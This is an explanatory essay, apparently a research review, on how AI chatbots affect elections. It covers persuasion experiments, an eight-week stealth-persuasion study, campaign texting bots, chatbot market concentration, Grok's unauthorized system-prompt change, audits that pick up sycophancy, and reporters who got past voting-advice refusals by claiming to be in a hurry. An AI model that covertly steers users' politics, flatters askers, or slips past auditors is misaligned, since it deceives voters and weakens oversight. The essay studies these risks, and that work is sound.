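A 10-point effect in Canada isn't directly comparable to Coughlin's persuasion rate of 28%, because the Canadian figure measures average movement on a scale and Coughlin's measures changed votes. If every opponent of a candidate moved from 20 to 30 out of 100, their average would rise by ten points, but the candidate might gain no votes.

The experiments also guarantee exposure. Researchers pay people to read the chatbot's messages and ask for their opinion minutes later, while radio listeners could leave the room and had weeks to forget what they had heard. Chen, Kalla and Le tested a real campaign advertisement in the same survey as the chatbots, and the result shows how much this can matter. The advertisement, 30 to 60 seconds long, raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition. If advertisements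 did that outside surveys, campaigns could win almost any referendum by buying enough airtime. Opinions are easier to change on tuition rules than on presidential candidates, where 49 advertisements tested in 2016 had little effect, but much of the 13.5 points probably comes from paying people to watch and questioning them immediately afterward.

Comparisons within the same survey are more useful. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 points, one and a half times as much as the advertisement did. They also took longer, with a median of about 600 words to read, so the advertisement may have raised support more per minute.

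The experiments could understate the effect of chatbots because they mostly measure one conversation, whereas the estimates for Fox reflect years of viewing. They could also overstate it, because only one side argues in each conversation, while the estimates for radio and television already include the effect of whatever rival broadcasters and campaigns did in reply.

The effect on an election also depends on how many people have such a conversation. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of opposing voters to talk to its chatbot, and one in 25 of those voters changes their mind and keeps the new view until polling day. The campaign would win over one opposing voter in 500, enough to decide only a very close election.

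### Which precedents this weakens

The small effects of political advertisements are the least reliable guide to how persuasive chatbots are, because an advertisement cannot answer questions and makes at most two or three points.

Canvassing is a closer precedent, and it had a high persuasion rate in New Haven. But the canvassers there missed most of the people they set out to visit, and such conversations have always taken a lot of labour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. A million of those conversations would cost £33 million in wages, whereas a chatbot can hold a million at once for very little. Broadcasting was cheap per person but gave everyone the same message, so evidence from earlier media doesn't show what happens when individual argument costs almost nothing.

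Party newspapers, whose readers mostly agreed with them already, are a better precedent. The experiments avoid this self-selection by paying people to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. In the study of expert persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Outside a paid survey, a committed Republican may be no keener to debate a Democratic chatbot than to subscribe to a Democratic newspaper. Rand makes a similar point in Waldron's account, that getting people to engage with a persuasive chatbot at all is "a high bar to clear".

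## What reaches people when they use chatbots in ordinary life

Outside paid experiments, a chatbot's effect on the public depends on its reach as well as its persuasiveness:

total effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

A chatbot's argument can reach a voter in three main ways. The voter may ask about politics, the company behind the chatbot may have it work arguments into conversations about other things, or a campaign may run a bot that contacts the voter.

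### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Researchers call it stealth persuasion when someone instructs a chatbot to favour a position in ordinary conversations without telling the user. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform that ran on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform before the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

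For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. If a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or similar subjects, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the participant's own view of UBI, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The researchers assigned 632 of them to one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and 514 took the final survey, which included that conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because a chatbot can plausibly mention it when answering many everyday questions.

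Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), a change barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a mock referendum. Stealth persuasion shifted the result by one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

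### Rare arguments and weak ones

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across universal basic income (UBI), but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics news story and suggested questions about money on every participant's home page. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the stealth group, though the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

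A mention was not always an argument for the side the researchers had assigned. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the share who heard such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people reached:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been much larger:

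0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the arguments cut it by a further factor of about five. The chatbot wrote about 54 words on UBI in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a conversation suited to a UBI argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. But these people were not a random group, so the difference may have another cause.

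Weekly surveys showed no sign that stealth persuasion builds up with repetition, as Fox News's influence seems to have done. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings to bring up UBI heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Even this group heard fewer than two arguments on average in eight weeks. The experiment therefore shows that frequent arguments are hard to deliver by stealth, but it provides little evidence about what effect they would have.

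### What users noticed

On a five-point scale, people in the stealth group rated the chatbot about 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more intent on persuading them than people with the ordinary version did. They were also about 0.14 points less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. That is plausible, but the stealth group trusted the platform as much as other participants did and did not send measurably fewer messages. All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so the study could not really show whether annoyed users would leave.

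Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on the subject should be easy to move, the researchers paid people to chat, and the home page steered them towards economics. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

The study may also have understated what a determined company could do. The researchers instructed the chatbot to show restraint and did not train a model specifically to persuade. People had used the chatbot for only a month before the arguments began, and they knew they might be shown persuasive material. The researchers also didn't test slanted sources, which could have larger effects than a passing remark.

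An earlier test on the same platform suggests that stealth persuasion would work better on a topic like social media than on UBI. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect on UBI. About 0.10 remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

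In that test, people were already talking about the subject, so the chatbot didn't need an excuse to raise it. A company that wanted to influence voters would probably do better by slanting its chatbot's answers to political questions than by inserting political remarks into other conversations. Its influence would then depend on how often people ask such questions.

### How often people ask about elections

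Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of conversations. Velez and colleagues found a similar share on their own platform, where 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms.

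On Election Day 2026, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share for elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). In the weeks before the 2024 election, elections accounted for just over 1% of all use of the company's products, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

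Elections seem to cause some of the interest in discussing politics with chatbots. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and nearly half ended in an explanation.

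These percentages can make political use look rarer than it is, because they are shares of conversations, not of people. If everyone had 100 conversations during a campaign, each with a 0.5% chance of being about the election, about 39% of people would have at least one about it. The true share is probably lower, since some users return to politics repeatedly. Claude's users may also be unusual. In April 2026, surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that only about 4% of American adults had used Claude in the previous week.

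In a National Conference on Citizenship survey cited in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. This is hard to reconcile with the Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, or about a fifth of all adults. The higher figure may include people who read an AI summary above their search results. Either way, tens of millions of Americans probably got some election information from AI in 2026, most of them without asking whom to support.

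### Who is open to influence?

It is unclear whether people who ask chatbots about politics are easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be the most politically engaged users, who are usually the hardest to persuade. A reader of the Free Systems article argues instead that people ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought may affect them more than an argument they didn't want.

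Both are probably right about different contests. Someone who follows politics closely is unlikely to change sides in a Senate race because of a chatbot, but may know nothing about the candidates for a local court. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or choosing when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often get little help from party labels in these contests, as in the Republican primaries where Fox News had one of its larger effects. If chatbots change votes, the change will probably be easiest to find in contests near the bottom of the ballot.

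Companies generally say that their chatbots don't tell people how to vote. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports how five chatbots responded when NPR posed as three New York voters. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the voter was in a hurry, ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Grok gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. Google's Gemini never did, and no chatbot gave a list to the independent voter.

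The test shows that the refusals are easy to get around. It is weaker evidence of persuasion, because the chatbots based the lists on preferences the voters had stated and gave nothing to the voter whose choice was most open. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to produce a particular response and did not represent normal use. Still, even uncommon requests can matter in a contest that only a few thousand people decide.

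A conversation with a chatbot can strengthen a view someone already has, even if the chatbot makes no recommendation. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the ballot with ChatGPT and called the chatbot "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that supports a voter's leaning and leave that voter more confident but no better informed.

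### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also affect an election by giving a voter the wrong date. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the mistake could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

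On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers reached it partly through the company's interface for software developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Innovating for the Public Good said its own comparison found similar answers on the ordinary website.

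In a different test, Schaul and Duncan report, the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every American county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name a congressional district. Of the rest, 22% named the wrong one, so about one in nine guides overall directed voters to House candidates they could not vote for. Some errors came from voter-guide websites written largely by AI. ChatGPT repeated a mistake about a Georgia county from a site whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop".

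Neither study measured what voters did with the answers. Many people would have checked an official site or noticed the mistake at the polling place, and some would have known even less without a chatbot. But wrong answers could lower turnout even when nobody intends to persuade, and persuasion experiments are not designed to detect that effect.

### When a campaign's bot sends a text

Campaigns can use AI to reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics. In 2026 a growing number of American campaigns used it to text back and forth with voters. A person usually writes the opening text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. These systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), and some campaigns use them to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, was "personally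 pretty against AI" but used it to hear from more voters.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) gives figures from Vector Political, a company that runs such conversations. About 5% to 10% of people reply to a text, and 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. Multiplying these ranges suggests that 0.5% to 2% of recipients exchange that many. By July the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts.

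If 1% of the voters who oppose a candidate had such a conversation, and it changed one vote in 25, as the 2024 American chatbot experiment suggested, the campaign would win over one in 2,500 of them. The real figure could be lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support the candidate. It could also be higher, because a campaign can text the same voter many times and each conversation costs very little.

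Human campaigners provide a useful benchmark. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Canvassing can still increase turnout, as it did in New Haven, which is easier than changing people's choice of candidate.

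A chatbot that is more persuasive than canvassers in a paid experiment may therefore gain few votes in a general election, where most people already have a party to guide them. But Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. AI might make this search cheaper, because the texting bots record what each voter cares about. Campaigns also persuaded people when they contacted them long before an election and the effect was measured immediately, although it then faded. A bot could contact those people again at little cost.

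Voters might not put up with this. Stefanie Party, an Ohio voter who sometimes received five political texts a day, told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed" and that she could not tell who had sent them.

### Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

Early American television left voters knowing less about local candidates. Chatbots could have the opposite effect, because voters use them for contests that get little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a Californian choosing among 61 candidates for governor, who asked Claude which best matched his values. Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election* argues that chatbots make researching candidates so much faster that people who never did it might start.

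The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that voters end up knowing more. People who had used AI told the Inquirer that they voted with more confidence, but they could have felt more confident without knowing more. Elliott Ash and colleagues tested BallotBot, a chatbot for voters, but a participant in a Free Systems discussion thought the trial was much too small to detect or rule out interesting effects.

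Any gain in knowledge may also be uneven. In the study by Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Candidates with more material online probably benefit too. When Johnson asked about immigration, ChatGPT described the West Virginia senator's record in detail but had found less about the challenger's position. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points.

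It is even less clear whether chatbots displace news, because usage figures record what people ask but not what they have stopped reading. Unlike early television, chatbots do pass on local reporting. In the same study, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations and national outlets 10.8%. But a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may not visit the newspaper that reported it. If enough readers stop visiting, local papers could lose the income that pays for their reporting, and chatbots would then have less to draw on. That harm would take years to appear, and a study of persuasion would not detect it.

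### Trust in institutions

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that the greater danger is how institutions use AI. He expects AI's effect on election results to remain limited because political views are hard to change, attention is scarce and people discount messages from sources they distrust. But if governments, parties and news organisations use AI carelessly, citizens may trust them less, even when the aim is to improve a service. People might also believe that politicians are using AI to rig elections when this is barely happening.

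The field experiment and the texting figures support the first half of this argument, at least for general elections. There is less evidence for the second half. Simon points out that people in many countries already dislike the use of AI by the media, governments and parties, but this doesn't show that AI use has reduced their trust. Trust was also low or falling in many countries for other reasons, and Simon considers elected leaders who violate the rule of law a more serious threat than persuasive AI.

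A loss of trust would damage democracy if it led people to stop voting or a losing side to reject a fair result. Both could happen even if chatbots changed few votes. The story of mass panic over *The War of the Worlds* lasted for decades although few listeners had been fooled, and a belief that chatbots had decided an election could be just as hard to correct.

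## Control by a few companies and conversations nobody else sees

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience that campaigns try to reach by text message, and it can change the chatbot's answers for all users at once. That resembles German radio in 1933. But anyone who distrusts one chatbot can open another, as American readers could buy another newspaper. Which comparison fits better depends largely on how many chatbots people use and whether anyone would notice a change in the answers.

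Three companies receive more than nine in ten visits to the main chatbot websites. The shares of visits below are Similarweb's estimates for October 2026, from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). The last column comes from a February survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026).

| Chatbot | Web visits, worldwide | Web visits, United States | US adults who ever use it |
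|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 62.9% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 16.5% | 24% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 14.8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 1.0% | no figure |
| Grok | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Meta AI | not counted | not counted | 14% |

The columns differ partly because counts of web visits leave out phone apps and chatbots inside other products, such as Copilot in Windows. Pew's percentages add up to well over 100 even though only about half of American adults use chatbots, so the average user has tried at least two. ChatGPT's lead is also less secure than it looks, since its share of worldwide visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026 before recovering slightly.

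Coup plotters between the wars targeted the presidential palace and then the radio station, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *After the Eighth Great Power*. Gaining the same control over chatbots today would require capturing at least three companies, which is harder than capturing one broadcaster but much easier than capturing several hundred newspapers.

### Measuring power by attention

Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. For American chatbot visits, the total is about 4,500. Prat (2015), in a draft of *Media Power*, cites national figures of 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, and notes that the Justice Department called any market below 1,500 unconcentrated. By this measure, the chatbot market is far more concentrated than any of the older media. But the index doesn't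 measure how much of their political information people get from chatbots.

The published version, *Media Power* (Prat, 2018), defines an owner's power as the ability to make voters choose candidates they would have rejected if reporting were unbiased. It calculates this power using attention share instead of sales. A source's attention share for one voter is one divided by the number of news sources that voter follows, or zero if the voter doesn't follow that source. The source's overall attention share, a, is the average across all voters.

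In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat (2019) use an imaginary country to show why it matters how many other sources an audience follows. Six sources each reach a third of voters. One is a television channel whose viewers follow nothing else, so its attention share is one third. Another is a newspaper whose readers also follow two websites, so its share is only one ninth.

Suppose that unbiased reporting would give candidate B a share s of the vote, and that one owner puts everything behind candidate A. In the worst case, the owner wins over a share of B's voters equal to its attention share, leaving B with (1 − a) × s. The result is a tie when that equals one half. The owner's power is the lead that B would otherwise have had:

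power = 2s − 1 = a/(1 − a)

The television channel could therefore turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. If only a share ν of voters are naive, meaning that they take biased news at face value, the formula becomes:

power = νa/(1 − νa)

To apply this to a chatbot provider, we need to know how many people get news from chatbots. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people do so each week, and for 1% a chatbot is the main source. Suppose that this 1% use nothing else and that the other 9% each follow four more sources. The combined attention share of all chatbots is then:

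0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 1/5 = 0.028

If the largest provider has 56.6% of this attention, as it has of web visits, its own share is about 0.016:

power = 0.016/(1 − 0.016) ≈ 0.016

In the worst case, the provider could overturn a lead of about 1.6 percentage points, or 0.4 points if only a quarter of voters are naive. If a provider's attention share reached 34%, the share Kennedy and Prat found for the BBC in 2017, it could in theory overturn a lead of 52 points, or nine points if a quarter of voters are naive.

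These are upper limits. Prat assumes that the owner cares only about the election and will sacrifice profit and reputation to win it, that naive voters suspect nothing and never switch to another source, that people divide their attention equally, and that rivals don't respond. In the 2015 draft, Prat calculates that News Corp, which then owned Fox, could have overturned a 22-point lead in 2012. When Prat instead sets the share of naive voters to match DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for Fox, the effects are about a tenth as large.

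Chatbot use is highly concentrated among a few companies, but chatbots still have a small share of the attention people give to news. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 61% of American adults said they never got news from a chatbot, while about three-quarters said they used news websites at least sometimes.

The formula may understate a provider's power because it treats a voter's sources as separate. According to the Reuters Institute, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether another source is reliable, so a provider could influence how much those people believe their newspapers. But 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a television bulletin, and this gives them a chance to hear what the first answer left out.

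### Hidden instructions: Grok and America.gov

A company can steer a chatbot's answers through hidden instructions, training or the sources the chatbot searches. Hidden instructions are the quickest method. Every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. An employee can rewrite it in minutes, and the change applies to every conversation.

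Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, was soon inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims had nothing to do with their questions and because Grok's replies on X are public.

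xAI explained two days later that an "unauthorized modification" had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. The company didn't say who was responsible. Whoever made the change had got around its review process, Engadget reports, and xAI promised extra checks and a team to watch for such incidents around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. It had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an unauthorised change too.

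The episode is much less reassuring about careful manipulation than about crude manipulation. If the new instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, the answers would have looked like ordinary bias and might have continued for months. Publishing prompts helps, but outsiders can't easily check that the published text is the one in use or trace the cause of a strange answer. When Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll in the same month, xAI did not at first say whether the same change was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025).

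A government chatbot is closer to captured radio. On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, whose chatbot answers questions from official sources. Its developers had help from Google's Gemini and from Grok. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot answered that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that while Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began declining to answer "political questions", including whether he had been impeached.

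The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the chatbot's settings. The timing makes a change likely, but the next day the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever. Whatever the cause, Americans could get the missing answers from any commercial chatbot or newspaper, a choice that German listeners in March 1933 did not have on the radio.

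### Training and open-weight models

Training is slower to change, and a slant that comes from it is harder to find. During post-training, a company rewards the model for some kinds of answer and not others, and the effects are spread across billions of numbers called weights. Reviewers can't read these numbers as they would a sentence, so outsiders can only question the model and look for patterns.

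Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The stealth-persuasion experiment partly used one such model, DeepSeek V3.2. Once people have copies, the developer can't change them overnight and a government can't withdraw them all, just as no ruler could shut every press that reprinted Luther.

But a downloaded model keeps whatever slant its training gave it, and open weights let many more people run chatbots with hidden instructions. Open weights also protect only the people who use independent copies. Someone who visits DeepSeek's own website depends on one company as much as a ChatGPT user does, and in Russia that site receives 32% of visits to the seven main chatbots.

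For now, open-weight models matter more as a fallback than as competitors to the large companies' chatbots. If every large company slanted its chatbot, somebody could use an open-weight model to offer an alternative at modest cost, but voters would first have to realise they needed one.

### Candidates who try to change the answers

Chatbots usually search the web before answering questions about current events, so outsiders can influence the answers by changing what the search finds. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's legislature, found that chatbots gave little information about him. One recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a question-and-answer page about himself to his website, the chatbot favoured him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about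 them* (2026).

This is one case, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. But the route is fast. The same article describes a test by Caucus AI, a company that tracks political answers, in which new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

Reuters obtained a more ambitious plan that a consulting firm had written for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, the Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the firm would create hundreds of policy pages, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and keep altering the material until the chatbots' answers reflected his platform. Such services cost from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month. The document shows what consultants are selling, but the campaign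 did not comment, so it is unclear what Minogue bought, if anything.

People in the field disagree about how well this works. Jordan Haines, whose team at the progressive group Run for Something built the tool that Lloyd used, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told the New York Times that the models change too much for anyone to control the process reliably. Haines has a product to promote, but both could be right. A little-known candidate can probably influence the models' answers, as Lloyd did, because little else has been written about them, while a famous candidate has to compete with thousands of articles.

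Publishing information on a topic where there was none can be good for voters. Paid placement is more worrying, because readers may take a chatbot's answer as an independent judgement when it rests on material that a campaign paid for. Careful publishers may also be losing influence over chatbots' answers. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. One likely reason is that many news organisations block AI companies from copying their work.

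### What auditors can and can't find

Opponents can hear a broadcast and answer it. Fred Cook could demand time to reply to Billy James Hargis because Hargis had attacked him on the radio. But a candidate may never learn that a chatbot disparaged them in a private conversation.

Yet auditors can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, changing one word at a time, which nobody could do with a canvasser. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models three sets of questions: the 62 items of the Political Compass Test, 25 from a Pew typology of voters, and 1,540 from Pew surveys for which Democrats' and Republicans' answers are known. All six models leaned left on all three sets. Earlier audits had found the same lean in other models and in several languages.

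The researchers also kept the questions identical and changed only who seemed to be asking, collecting 30,990 responses. When they described the asker as a conservative Republican, the answers shifted considerably. Models tend to give answers that users seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Some of the measured lean may therefore reflect answers tailored to the sort of person who seems likely to give a chatbot a political questionnaire.

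This makes the leftward average a poor guide to what a Republican hears. It also changes the likely harm, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone mostly makes people surer of the views they already have, whereas one that pushes everyone to the left could win votes for one party. Even a real lean in questionnaire answers need not move many votes, since answering a questionnaire is not an attempt to persuade.

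An audit would probably have missed the chatbot in the stealth-persuasion experiment. It argued against each person's view of universal basic income, so an auditor who averaged its answers might have found no lean. It also rarely raised the subject. Velez and colleagues had a second model check whether each remark sounded forced, and they deleted the reply's closing paragraph if it did. Users noticed slightly more bias, but they could not have told an auditor what to look for.

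Audits can also miss omissions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss one party's scandals can pass a test that scores only the opinions it expresses, and America.gov's refusals would have looked neutral to someone who hadn't seen the earlier answers. Audits also go out of date, since a company can change a prompt the next day. A company with something to hide could also recognise auditors, who tend to use new accounts and ask many similar questions. Auditing works best for detecting a steady slant that applies to everybody, which is also the kind that can move the most votes.

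### When both sides have a chatbot

Rival persuaders might cancel each other out, as competing party newspapers may have done. In a 2015 draft, Prat points out that an owner does less damage when another owner is biased in the opposite direction, and that adding a right-leaning source to left-leaning ones may leave voters better off.

This works only if the rivals differ and the same voters hear both. Party newspapers differed and declared their loyalties. The six models in the audit all leaned the same way, and chatbots generally present themselves as neutral, so users have less reason to discount what they read. If companies started offering openly partisan chatbots, users would probably choose one that shared their politics. That would limit how many votes each chatbot could win, but few people would hear the other side.

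Politicians can also counter a chatbot by attacking its credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that telling people in a short message that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, which left most of its effect intact. Politicians can make this accusation just as easily when the chatbot is accurate.

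Little direct evidence exists on what happens when two chatbots compete for the same voter. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares 192 debates on British politics, 144 of them between two models, but it was designed to assess the debaters, not to track voters who had heard both. Chatbots may differ in their effects even when the technology is equal, as those supporting Harris and Trump did in 2024.

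A better model would help a campaign, but probably less than a larger audience would. In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier British experiments, using ten times more computing power in training increased the effect of a conversation with the best models by about a sixth, whereas reaching twice as many similar voters would double the total effect. Two campaigns with slightly unequal chatbots might therefore nearly cancel each other out, provided both could get voters to talk to them.

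A campaign and a chatbot provider are much less evenly matched. The campaign has to find voters who will answer its texts, while people bring their questions to the provider. If the provider slanted its answers, the campaign couldn't reply until it learned what those answers said.

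## Defences against AI persuasion and the speed at which they form

A company could slant its chatbot's answers for months before anyone outside noticed. The harm would depend largely on the defences already in place. The history of print and broadcasting suggests judging a defence by whether it limits harm, whether somebody could capture or abuse it, and whether it exists before most people use the medium.

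### Have chatbots spread faster than television?

The American government licensed commercial television in 1941, and nineteen years later 87% of households had a set. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to company figures in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). By autumn 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to Sacra, an investment research firm.

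These figures overstate the gap. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are about one in seven people worldwide, while the television figure is a share of households in one rich country. The nineteen years also include the wartime ban on new stations and the licensing freeze. In many markets, television reached 70% of households about five years after stations could open. Chatbots reached about half of American adults in a little over three years, roughly the same pace. Households with a television also watched it for hours a day, whereas many people use a chatbot only occasionally.

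Television reached some cities years before others, so Gentzkow could measure its effect on turnout. ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, which leaves researchers few places without it for comparison. If chatbots gradually displace local news, the harm may be harder to detect than television's was, which would delay any defence against it.

Chatbots also change while governments are writing rules for them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act's rules on AI meant to influence elections will not apply until December 2027.

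Chatbots are already in mass use in the United States by the standard used earlier for radio and television, a quarter of the population. But far fewer people regularly get news from them, so defences against political persuasion could still form before most people use chatbots for politics.

### A warning before the conversation

The simplest defence is to tell people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this on 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their views on a political question, exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot that usually argued against them, and then rated their views again. A randomly chosen group first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade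 or manipulate.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. Across both experiments, warnings cut this movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). The second experiment is weaker evidence on its own, because the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance.

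Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this did not clearly protect them more than the general warning did. The general warning is therefore more useful, because anyone can give it without knowing a particular chatbot's instructions. Among people who saw a warning, trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be due to chance.

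### Why a label is not enough

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults to chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and chose 60 issues on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade.

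The conversation moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label gave no protection, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, at least 98% said afterwards that they had been, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

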